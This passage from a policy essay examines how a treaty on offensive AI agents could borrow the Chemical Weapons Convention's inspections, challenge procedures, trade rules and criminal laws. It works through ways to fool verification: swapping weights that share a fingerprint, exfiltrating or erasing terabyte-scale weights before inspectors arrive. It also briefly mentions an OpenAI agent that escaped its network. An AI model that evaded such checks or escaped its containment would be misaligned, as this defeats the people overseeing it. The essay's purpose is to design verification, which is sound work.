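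Anthropic did not use its power to veto this review or remove parts of it. It withheld more from publication in November, when METR had much wider access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so that confidential information would not help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

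In both cases, reviewers with private evidence reached a less reassuring conclusion than the company had. This is a good argument for access, although we can't tell from two reviews of one cooperative company what a reluctant one would reveal. The OPCW's rules would also have changed the outcome in November, because a government can attach comments to an inspection report but cannot remove the inspectors' findings. The details would still have stayed confidential, but other governments might have learned more than the public did.

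In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them are too close socially to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR discloses the social ties. A treaty could make access permanent, but its inspectors would come from the same small group of specialists, so the staff shortage and the social ties would remain.

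### Secrets at risk on both sides

Fear of exposing trade secrets has blocked inspections before. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information. An AI developer has more to lose than a chemical company, because a rival who gets a model's weights has the finished product, while one who learns a chemical formula still has to build a plant. Inspectors could reduce this risk by leaving at the site any equipment they had used on the weights.

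Testing can also uncover sensitive information about third parties' technology, such as unknown security flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, and the company published both.

The next discovery was more serious. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and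 do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

If treaty inspectors had been running those tests, people from several countries might have learned of the weaknesses at once. Their governments would have wanted the details, and the US government would have had good reason to stop the inspectors from sharing them. The treaty could give inspectors only the score and require the developer to tell whoever can fix the flaw. That works for a browser, which has a manufacturer, but a weakness in mathematics that every country uses has no single owner. Other treaty members would object if only the developer's government knew about it, and telling more people would create more chances for a leak. No rule seems likely to satisfy everyone, so countries would probably try to keep their most capable unreleased models away from foreign testers.

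The discovery matters for verification too, because fingerprints, commitments and proofs all depend on cryptography. If a company could create two sets of weights with the same fingerprint, it could submit one for testing and run the other. The companies haven't said which algorithms are weak, so outsiders can't yet check whether a proposed verification system uses one of them. Designers could guard against a weak algorithm by recording two fingerprints based on different mathematics and making each easy to replace.

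### Hiring people who could do the work

Inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that arms control has usually recruited from fields where private companies offered few alternatives. AI inspectors would have skills that companies also want to hire. Paying fifty inspectors $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, roughly a quarter of the OPCW's 2026 budget. The OPCW also makes its staff leave after seven years, so it already loses experienced people. Companies could lend their own engineers, but those engineers would be inspecting their employer or its competitors.

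Inspectors couldn't read all of a developer's records themselves. When Anthropic searched its records after the break-ins of 2026, a first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and the company's model Claude then reviewed those, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A person who read 100 a day would need about 250 years. Inspectors would have to use AI too, but the most capable models belong to the companies under inspection. A competitor's model or an open-weight model would be more independent, though perhaps worse at spotting what a stronger model had hidden.

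The Uppsala researchers would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring of things like electricity use and chip exports, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. In their data on 33 treaties, international inspection bodies used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. Remote monitoring would save staff, but the researchers expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so the methods would need constant revision.

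Resident inspectors are another option. From 1988, the United States kept about 30 people beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years to watch every truck that left the gate. A similar team at a large data centre could make sure that nobody bypassed the monitoring equipment or moved chips at night. But watching the gate would not be enough, because model weights, unlike missiles, can be sent out over a network.

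### Which claims inspectors could confirm

The table assumes a developer that keeps records and admits inspectors.

| Claim | Possible now | Possible within a few years, with serious investment | No known check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trained only what it declared | Count chips and measure power at known sites | Re-run parts of declared training; account for all computing at known sites | Rule out training at unknown sites |
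| The tested model is the one in use | Compare fingerprints; repeat sampled answers | Prove sampled answers cheaply without showing the weights | Rule out a hidden model on unmonitored machines |
| Copies of the weights are only where they should be | Confirm listed copies | Make copies unreadable to thieves | Rule out unlisted copies |
| Cyber functions reach only approved users | Audit user lists and logs; send test requests | Compare complete logs inside a joint data centre | Control what users do with the results |

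Inspectors could check access by approved users reasonably well today. They could also begin matching the tested model to the one in use, and that check should become much stronger if proofs come to take less computation. Checking the claim about training probably has to wait for snapshots, network devices and a joint data centre, and even then the check would cover only known sites. Nobody knows how to confirm that no stray copies exist. A government that secretly kept one could pass every other check at its declared data centres and run its agents elsewhere.

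## Inspections on demand after an accusation

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of another member, including at undeclared sites that routine inspections can't reach. The accused member has no right to refuse. No member is known to have demanded a challenge inspection in the almost three decades the convention has been in force.

### From the request to the report

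Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the deadlines. The accuser sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request must identify the accused state, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the rule the accuser thinks that state has broken. It must also include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. The accuser can withhold the exact location until shortly before the team arrives, which gives the accused state less warning.

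The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and starts preparing a team. The inspection then goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all Council members vote to stop it because they judge the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. That takes 31 of the 41 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) points out that an accuser therefore needs only 11 members on its side.

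The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. The table shows the slowest timetable the rules allow at an undeclared site if the team lands exactly 12 hours after that notice.

| Hours after notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The accused state learns which site the team will visit |
| 12 | The team lands |
| 24 | The accused state must start recording vehicles that leave the site |
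| 36 | It must have accepted the accuser's perimeter or proposed another |
| 48 | The team reaches the perimeter and watches the exits itself |
| 120 | The inspectors get inside |
| 204 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

Most of the delay comes from arguing about the perimeter, the line around the area under inspection. The accuser draws it at least 10 metres outside any building. The accused state may propose a different line, as long as it contains all of the first. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the accused state's line is used. Greengarden notes that a bigger area can keep inspectors away from the buildings they care about and leave more places to hide things.

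At a declared chemical plant, the boundary in the declaration usually serves as the inspection perimeter. The host must bring the team there within 24 hours of the team's landing, and the briefing before entry may last no more than three hours. The operator of a declared plant thus has at most 39 hours to prepare, while the operator of a secret one may have 120.

While they wait, inspectors may sample air, soil and waste water in a 50-metre band outside the perimeter. They may also photograph traffic and inspect departing vehicles, but may not search people or private cars.

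Inspections inside the site follow rules called managed access, which let the host protect its secrets as long as it answers the accusation. The host must allow as much access as it can within its constitutional limits on searches. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present, or let inspectors choose a few buildings to see rather than see them all. It must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the accusation, for example by lifting part of a cover. A factory accused of storing sarin among its submarine parts could cover the parts while inspectors swabbed the floor.

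No citizen of the accusing or accused country may serve on the team, though the accuser can send an observer if the host agrees. The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its office and a final one within 30 days. The final report gives the facts and assesses how far the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether the accused broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it did, the accuser may have to pay part of the cost.

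### Why nobody has asked

OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed in July that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. No request has become public since. The organisation trains its inspectors for the task, but 51 of the 193 members had not told it where a team could enter the country, and 20 had not provided usable visa information. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that the organisation was also missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid.

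Members have had reason to request challenge inspections. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that a rare toxin, epibatidine, had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison two years earlier. Germany (2026) told the Executive Council that this revealed a second undeclared Russian weapons programme, in addition to the one that made novichok. Challenge inspections are meant for such suspicions, but the five countries chose a milder procedure, in which the Council asks the accused state for an explanation within ten days. They made their request on 5 March and Russia replied on 13 March. According to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026), France sent the Council a further letter on 4 May.

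An inspection might not have settled whether Russia poisoned Alexey Navalny. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that the poison probably came from an ordinary laboratory, where staff could easily remove the traces before inspectors arrived (*Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*).

Russia has also avoided demanding a challenge inspection. Its ambassador says Russia has found a system for producing toxic substances in Ukraine, which would be grounds for one. Instead, Russia has asked the OPCW to send experts to Russia to look into Ukraine's alleged use of such substances, as the state news agency Sputnik reports in *莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况* (2026). Ukraine counts more than 12,500 incidents in which Russian forces used chemical munitions, according to *Addressing the threat from chemical weapons use* (2026), by its Permanent Representation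 to the OPCW. Ukraine asked the Council in July 2025 to set up an investigation, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*, but it did not demand a challenge inspection either.

These milder options are less risky for the accuser. A challenge request has to explain the suspicion, and the OPCW passes the request on to the accused. In 2000 the United States accused Iran of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent but never asked for an inspection. Greengarden cites the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker, who thought the US may have wanted to protect its intelligence sources. The accused may also retaliate with a request of its own. And if inspectors find nothing, a guilty government can present the result as proof of innocence.

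Members don't agree on when they may demand an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have held that an accuser must first try every form of consultation. The European Union disagrees, and the text supports its position. A draft said members "shall" make every effort to consult, but negotiators changed this to "should, whenever possible".

The OPCW's staff cannot make up for this reluctance because the organisation cannot start an investigation by itself, as the Director-General reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

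### Syria, Iran and Russia

Greengarden argues that the United States should have made the first request in April 2018. On 7 April a Syrian government helicopter dropped a chlorine bomb on Douma, near Damascus, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to chemical weapons. Greengarden reasons that if they could target the sites, they could have given inspectors the coordinates. The request need not have exposed any spies, because videos of chemical attacks were plentiful. A joint request would have made it harder to single out one country for retaliation, and Greengarden counts 12 Council members likely to support it, one more than necessary.

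He is probably right that the request would have survived the Council, but it is much less certain that inspectors would have found anything. The missiles' main target was a research centre at Barzah, which OPCW inspectors had already visited twice in 2017. They had found no listed chemicals, though Syria had more than five weeks' warning before the first visit. Another visit that found nothing would have helped Assad. But a request aimed at the right site might have exposed, years earlier, the weapons that inspectors found after his fall. The accusers would have had to know which site that was before requesting a challenge inspection.

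*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil 2024) compares how the nuclear and chemical inspectorates dealt with three suspected violators. One was Iran, where an opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear programme in 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency then sent inspectors, found violations and reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The pressure led to a 2015 agreement that limited the programme, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018.

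Russia protected Syria by using its Security Council veto to block penalties stronger than the 2021 suspension of Syria's OPCW rights. Syria regained those rights under a new government on 9 July 2026, in a decision sponsored by 67 countries, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. Syria returned to cooperation because Assad fell, which no inspector or Council vote caused.

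Russia has its own veto, so it doesn't need another state to protect it. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW considered the evidence before it "insufficiently substantiated", and no official investigation followed. Russia did, however, lose its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, and in November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win election, with 46 votes, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026).

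Wasil concludes that enforcement depends on what powerful states want. The Iranian case supports this most clearly. Inspectors' findings led to sanctions when the major powers were willing to act together, and the resulting deal weakened when one of them changed its position. An AI treaty would probably face the same problem as the Russian case from the start, because the United States and China, which lead in AI, both have vetoes on the UN Security Council.

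### Grounds for suspecting a hidden AI project

A member that suspected another of hiding offensive AI agents could look for four kinds of evidence, but most would show only part of a breach.

*Power use.* The 10,000 chips in the earlier training example draw about 14 megawatts, which a foreign government might infer from satellite pictures of cooling equipment and power lines. It would then know that somebody was computing on a large scale, but not what they were computing. A single eight-chip server running trained agents draws only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

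If export records show 10,000 more chips entering a country than its declarations account for, the gap is a good reason to ask questions. But an inspection request has to name a building, and the gap doesn't show which building the extra chips are in.

*Traces of an attack* are the best evidence that someone has used an agent, but they often lead to rented or hijacked machines in a country whose government knows nothing about the attack. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't tell whose model had attacked it.

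*Whistleblowers.* An insider can say which model exists, where it is and what it is for. Besides the Iranian case, Wasil and colleagues describe two defectors who revealed a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people and that other governments had missed for years. But if only 20 people know about a model, a request that repeats what one of them said puts all 20 under suspicion. To protect the insider, an accuser could use their information to choose the site but base the written request on chip records and electricity use.

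The treaty sets no standard of proof for a request, so any of these might be enough to send inspectors. Under an AI treaty with the same voting rule, the council would rarely block an inspection, because a major power requesting one could usually find 11 allies among the 41 members. Finding evidence on site would be harder than getting the inspection approved.

### Two terabytes in 27 minutes

Take a model with a trillion weights, also called parameters, stored at two bytes each. It occupies 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second moves it in

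1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds,

or just under 27 minutes. In the 12 hours between the notice and the team's landing, the owner could send out 27 copies one after another. If the inspectors got inside only after 120 hours, a connection of 37 megabits a second, slower than many people have at home, would have been enough for one copy. The owner could also put the model on a portable drive and hand it to an employee, since the treaty's exit checks don't cover people on foot.

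Once a copy is stored elsewhere, erasing the original is even quicker. If the file is encrypted, destroying the key makes it unreadable in seconds. Shorter notice would therefore achieve little. Even if inspectors arrived without warning, the owner could erase the weights before letting them in, and might have sent a copy abroad months earlier.

Chemicals are much harder to get rid of than a model. Greengarden describes how a forensic team found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village in Iraq more than four years after the bombing. Even chlorine, which disperses quickly, reacts with wood and concrete to form compounds that inspectors can detect later. A model leaves no equivalent residue in a data centre, but some things in and around the data centre do last.

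| Evidence | How quickly the owner could remove it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Seconds, with encryption | Which model was there |
| Logs kept on site | Minutes to hours | Which jobs ran |
| Wear counters in storage drives | Hours to days, by replacing the drives | How heavily someone used them |
| Chips and servers | Days | How much computing the site could do |
| Power and cooling equipment | Weeks to months | Roughly the same |
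| Records of power companies, chip sellers and victims | Out of the owner's hands, though perhaps not the government's | The scale of the computing or the attack |

Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which weigh about 130 kilograms each and more than 160 tonnes in total. Workers would have to disconnect and load 26 servers an hour, day and night, to clear the building before inspectors reached the exits at hour 48. A determined government might manage this, but it would then have to explain why a hall with a 14-megawatt power supply was empty.

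The most durable evidence thus shows how much computing a site could do, but almost nothing about hacking. A treaty could allow for this by making it a breach to run an unregistered cluster above a certain size, whatever it was used for. Inspectors would then only have to find the chips. Challenge inspections would therefore be a reasonable check on secret training, but not on a government that runs a few agents on one server.

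Inspectors have a better chance at declared data centres. If monitoring devices already recorded how much data left the building, a burst of 2 terabytes one hour after the notice would be suspicious. But a large cloud company might send out that much every few minutes, so the burst would stand out only at a quiet site. A treaty could also require the company to keep its logs with someone outside its control, so that erasing the local copies would not destroy the record.

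### Alarms that need no accuser

Since governments hesitate to accuse each other, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global monitoring network in which unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection. They argue that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a powerful patron, so verification can't depend on a state being willing to accuse another. Members could still request inspections. Wasil and colleagues mention a related idea, advanced chips that alert an international authority when they detect unauthorised code or network connections.

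The proposal addresses a real weakness, and an alarm would also spare the accuser from revealing its sources or inviting retaliation. But the proposal leaves the triggers to be calibrated in later work, and calibrating them is difficult because honest data centres vastly outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose the network checks 2,000 data centres every month and four of them are hiding something. If the trigger goes off by mistake in 1 percent of checks, it produces about 240 false alarms a year. Even if it also catches three of the four dishonest data centres, only one alarm in 81 is real. Inspecting after every alarm would take more visits than the 200 the OPCW made to the whole chemical industry in 2024.

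A stricter trigger that went off by mistake in 0.1 percent of checks would reduce the false alarms to 24, but it might catch only one cheat. Most false alarms would come from ordinary events, such as a product launch, a heatwave that makes the cooling work harder, or a new customer with a large job.

Asking for an explanation before sending inspectors would filter out many of these cases. The Convention's clarification procedure, which has a ten-day limit, would work well for this. A ten-day delay would defeat the purpose of a surprise inspection at a chemical store, but it would matter less at a data centre, where the weights could be gone within an hour anyway and the power supply would still be there two weeks later. The delay would mostly put logs and chips at risk, so the treaty should require the owner to preserve both as soon as the alarm is raised.

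Somebody also has to decide what counts as unusual. If members voted on it, those with the most data centres would push for a threshold that was rarely crossed. If the threshold were published, cheats would know how far they could go, and they could hide a training run by running pointless calculations to keep power use steady all year. A secret threshold would be harder to evade, but a country inspected three times in a year would suspect that the threshold had been set to target it. A reasonable compromise might be to publish the method and the kinds of data used, let technical staff set the exact numbers, and have outside auditors check each year whether some countries were flagged disproportionately often.

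The network would depend on governments for much of its data, since they could order power companies to falsify readings or cut the connection. The treaty would have to treat a missing feed as an alarm too. It should also keep the Council's power to stop an inspection by a three-quarters vote, in case of an obvious malfunction. A patron would struggle to get the 31 votes required, but if an ordinary majority could cancel alarms, the political bottleneck would return.

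Automatic triggers solve only the problem of who makes the accusation. The accused government can still refuse to let inspectors in, and if they get in and find a breach, other governments still have to decide how to respond. In Syria's case, the facts had been public for years before member states suspended its rights.

### Armed forces and spy agencies

The Convention allows challenge inspections at military bases. Managed access makes these tolerable because inspectors can look for a nerve agent without learning much else. For example, testing a swab only for listed chemicals reveals nothing about the radar in the next room.

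At an intelligence agency's data centre, the evidence and the secrets are stored on the same chips in the same form. The Convention specifically permits a site to cover its computers and log them off. At a chemical plant this hides little that matters to the inspection, but at a data centre inspectors would see only covered cabinets. The agency would still have to show by other means that it was not using the machines for anything prohibited, and nobody has found a way to detect hacking ability as a swab detects chemicals. The agency could run an agreed test in front of the inspectors and reveal only the score, but it would choose which model to test.

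An accuser could also use a request to spy, naming a rival agency's most secret site to learn how large it is, how much power it uses and how its guards react. The penalty for abuse, a share of the inspection's cost, would be small compared with the value of that information. Governments that rely on their cyber forces would expect this and either demand an exemption for such sites or plan to refuse entry.

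A narrower right of inspection might be acceptable. Inspectors at a military data centre could count chips, read the electricity meter and check that the network was sealed off from the internet, without access to the models. They would learn how much computing power the armed forces had and whether an agent could easily escape, as OpenAI's did in July, but not what the agents could do or whom they were attacking. Even this would be more than any government now tells its rivals about its cyber forces.

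## States, criminals and open models outside the treaty

Every kind of inspection depends on a government that has joined the treaty and lets inspectors in. Inspections therefore don't cover states that never join, members that cheat in secret, criminals inside member states, or anyone holding downloaded or stolen weights. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with non-members, provides for challenge inspections and penalties to deal with cheating, and obliges members to pass criminal laws against private use of chemical weapons. It has no rule for people with a downloaded copy, because a nerve agent can't be downloaded the way model weights can.

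### The four states that stayed out

Israel signed the Convention on the first day it could, 13 January 1993, but has never ratified it. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. In October 2003, when just over 150 states had joined, the members adopted a plan to persuade the rest to join. Membership reached 193 in 2018 and has not risen since.

The plan relies mostly on diplomatic contacts and invitations. North Korea did not formally respond to any in the year to August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025). The OPCW kept in touch with Egypt's diplomats. Israel sent six observers to the members' annual conference, where its ambassador gave a speech, and South Sudan sent two. South Sudan was still outside the treaty almost eight years after one of its officials told the conference in December 2017 that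 it had "no reason to sit on the fence" and Arab News reported that it was joining.

Threats worked faster on Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks of the Ghouta attack, while the United States was considering air strikes. But Syria then filed a false declaration, so the threats got it to join but not to comply fully. Egypt has long refused to join while Israel remains outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and invitations don't address that objection.

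Some of these states would matter more to a cyber treaty than they do to the chemical one. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. Israel is home to some of the best-known spyware sellers.

### Chemical trade with non-members

Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a shipment. Since 29 April 2000 the Convention has also banned trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. Schedule 3 chemicals may still go to a non-member if its government certifies that they will be used only for permitted purposes and will not leave the country. The certificate must also list the quantities, the uses, and the final users' names and addresses, according to a guide to trade rules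 by OPCW staff.

An Egyptian ink maker therefore can't buy pure thiodiglycol from a German supplier, but an Egyptian cosmetics company can buy triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, with the right certificate. The Schedule 2 ban exempts some weak mixtures and consumer goods packaged for personal use, so Egyptian shops can still import ballpoint pens. Some members have stricter rules than the treaty. According to BIS, the United States requires a licence for every export of a Schedule 1 chemical, even to another member.

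These rules put little pressure on the states that remain outside the treaty. South Sudan has hardly any chemical industry, and North Korea is already under heavy UN sanctions. The other two can still buy the chemicals that industry uses in bulk.

Gaps in members' own laws weaken the rules further. By July 2024 only 132 members, or 68 percent, had laws that fully covered reporting on trade in Schedule 2 chemicals, according to OPCW (2024). A smuggler could route an order through one of the other members.

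The trade rules also restrict countries that stay outside the Convention more than members that secretly violate it. Syria remained a State Party after the other members suspended its rights in 2021, so the Convention's ban on Schedule 2 trade with non-members still didn't apply to it, although many governments had imposed their own sanctions.

### Weights, chips, rented computers and paid access

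An AI treaty could apply similar rules to the tiers in the illustrative schedule. It would have to cover outsiders obtaining a finished model, building their own, or using one that runs on somebody else's computers.

| What the outsider wants | Possible rule for non-members | How an outsider could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 agents and Tier 2 weights | No transfers | Steal a copy, or get one from a member |
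| Tier 3 weights | Transfers with a certificate of use | Download a similar open-weight model |
| Advanced chips | Licences, with each chip's serial number on a register | Buy through middlemen |
| Rented computing | Providers identify customers and report large jobs | Divide the work among front companies |
| Paid access to Tier 2 models | Safeguards stay on | Use a stolen or borrowed account |

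The Convention's ban on passing chemicals to a third country would be hard to enforce for model weights, because a country could pass on a copy and still have its own to show inspectors.

Chips give members more leverage than chemicals do because they come from fewer suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced ones. However, Taiwan can't join the Convention because the UN does not recognise it as a state. An AI treaty with the same membership rules would need a special arrangement to include the most important chip factories.

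Renting out chips is easier to control than selling them, because the hardware stays where inspectors can visit it and the provider can end the contract at any time. A chemical supplier has no such control after delivery. But customers could evade a reporting threshold by splitting their orders. If providers had to report any customer using more than 1,000 chips, an army that wanted 10,000 could rent 500 through each of 20 front companies. It would struggle to train a frontier model this way, because training works best when the chips have fast connections to each other, but it could run thousands of agents without much difficulty, since they don't need to be in the same building.

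Developers have the most control when they sell access to a model on their own servers. They can log requests and close suspicious accounts. A certificate from the customer's government would add little protection if that government wanted the access for its own hackers, and Schedule 3 certificates have the same weakness.

### American export controls

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued the first rule to require export licences for model weights. The rule, called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also sorted countries into three groups for advanced chip sales. Eighteen close allies could buy the chips almost freely, while countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect refusal. Most others received a quota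 of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, which a government could double by reaching a security agreement with the United States.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries that faced quotas.

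The rule would not have stopped the spread of open-weight models, because it exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since a licence would achieve little if foreigners could download something better. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. Publishing a recipe for sarin doesn't shrink the chemical schedules in this way, because anyone making it still needs the ingredients.

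A state that joins the Convention gains access to Schedule 2 trade whether or not it is an American ally. Under the 2025 American rule, however, a country in the middle group could earn a bigger quota but had no set procedure for joining the top group.

Chip controls began earlier and have lasted longer. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has repeatedly changed which chips China may buy. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. Previously it would normally have refused them. Sellers had to show, among other conditions, that the exports would not leave American customers short of chips.

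Smugglers have also evaded the controls. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At around $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips, or about half the cluster in the earlier training example. Renting chips has been another way around the controls, because export law mainly covers shipments. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access.

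A treaty might do better by getting other suppliers and transit countries to apply the same rules. Lewis (2026) argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that unilateral export controls cannot replace an agreement, and that an AI agreement without China would have limited value. Even a perfect chip embargo would mostly affect training, because a group that has already downloaded a model needs only one server to run it.

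### Criminal law and Resolution 1540

The Convention binds governments, so it reaches criminals through national law. Each member must ban people on its territory, and its citizens abroad, from doing what the treaty forbids states to do. By early 2026, 131 of the 193 members had reported laws covering the required minimum, according to OPCW (2026). Another 36 had laws covering only part of it, and 26 had reported no such law or had sent no information. The OPCW helps countries one at a time. A Marshall Islands delegation that included three members of parliament visited its headquarters in July 2025, and the country adopted its law that September.

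The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* extended similar duties to the rest of the world. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every UN member, including the four states outside the Convention. All members must refuse support to private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass and enforce laws against such groups. They must also guard and account for related materials, police their borders, and control exports, including who the final users are.

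The resolution does not send inspectors to check compliance. It created a committee to review implementation for at most two years, but Security Council Report's *S/RES/2663* records that the Council has since extended the committee's mandate to November 2032. The resolution also covers only private groups, so North Korea could keep its own chemical weapons without breaching it, though other UN resolutions forbid them.

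A similar resolution on AI could take effect much faster than a treaty because it would not need ratification by each country, although any of the Council's five permanent members could veto it. It would also need careful definitions, because Resolution 1540 applies to any person or organisation not acting under a state's lawful authority. That includes OpenAI, Anthropic and almost every chemical company. Chemical companies can comply because their stocks are not weapons under the purpose test. If an AI resolution simply banned private possession of agents that can break into computers, it would outlaw the leading commercial models and many defenders' tools.

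Most countries already treat unauthorised hacking as a crime, so a new law would help mainly by letting police act before an attack. It might cover training an agent to break into computer systems or knowingly supplying one to a criminal. The law would still depend on governments being willing to enforce it. Ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, have often worked from countries that leave them alone as long as they attack foreigners. A resolution that banned only active support for such gangs would let those governments continue to tolerate them.

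### Aum Shinrikyo's sarin

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, showed how much a private group could do before the Convention took effect. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, puts its membership at 20,000 to 40,000 and reports one leader's estimate that it was worth about $1.5 billion in March 1995. The cult recruited young scientists and built a sarin plant inside Satyan 7, a building that supposedly housed a shrine. Its engineers bought good equipment openly and designed the plant to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year.

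On 27 June 1994 cult members released sarin from a vehicle in Matsumoto, where three judges were about to rule on a land dispute involving the cult. Eight people died. On 20 March 1995 members carried plastic bags of sarin onto Tokyo subway trains and pierced them with umbrella tips. This attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800, according to *Other Violent Incidents* by Japan's Ministry of Justice.

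These attacks were terrible, but they achieved far less than the cult's money and plans might suggest. By the time of the Tokyo attack, an accident had shut down the plant, and the cult had failed to recruit Russian weapons engineers to help restart it. In an earlier attempt to kill the leader of a rival sect, the sprayer malfunctioned and contaminated the operators.

Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, attributes much of this to the way the cult worked. Unskilled followers ran the equipment, and the people who developed the poisons also had to design the sprayers and carry out the attacks. The cult divided its money among many weapons and even tried to manufacture its own assault rifles, although it could have bought them in Russia, where it had branches. Secrecy made the work harder, as did the need to persuade experts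 to believe in the group's cause, when a government could simply hire them for a month.

The criminal laws required by the Convention might have helped the police, since Japan outlawed the production and possession of chemical weapons only after the Tokyo attack. *Tokyo terror and chemical arms control*, an article published that year in Arms Control Today, noted that all 159 signatories would have needed laws against such groups if the treaty had been in force. Routine inspections would probably not have helped. Japan has declared about 600 facilities a year, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but the cult would have been very unlikely to declare its shrine.

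In 1996 Gee, then head of verification at the body preparing for the OPCW, made a similar case for criminal laws in *CBW Terrorism and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. He expected such laws to help police step in while a group was still trying to make a weapon. The laws can do little where no government is in control. In 2024 OPCW investigators named Islamic State as the perpetrator of a chemical attack in Syria.

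Gee also doubted that weapon recipes on the internet added much to the danger, because chemical weapons are much harder to make outside a laboratory. Terrorists would still need chemical engineers. An AI agent, unlike a recipe, can do much of the skilled work itself. Its operator doesn't have to recruit a large team or trust its members to keep a secret, and a failed attempt doesn't poison anyone. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, an eight-chip server costs about $14,600 a month to rent.

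Criminals would still face limits. Irregular found that evading detection was GPT-6 Astra's weak point, and a thief who hacks a bank still has to move and launder the money. Most break-ins also do less harm than a nerve agent attack. But Aum Shinrikyo was held back mainly by problems with staffing, equipment and accidents, and a downloaded model greatly reduces all three.

### Four to seven months behind

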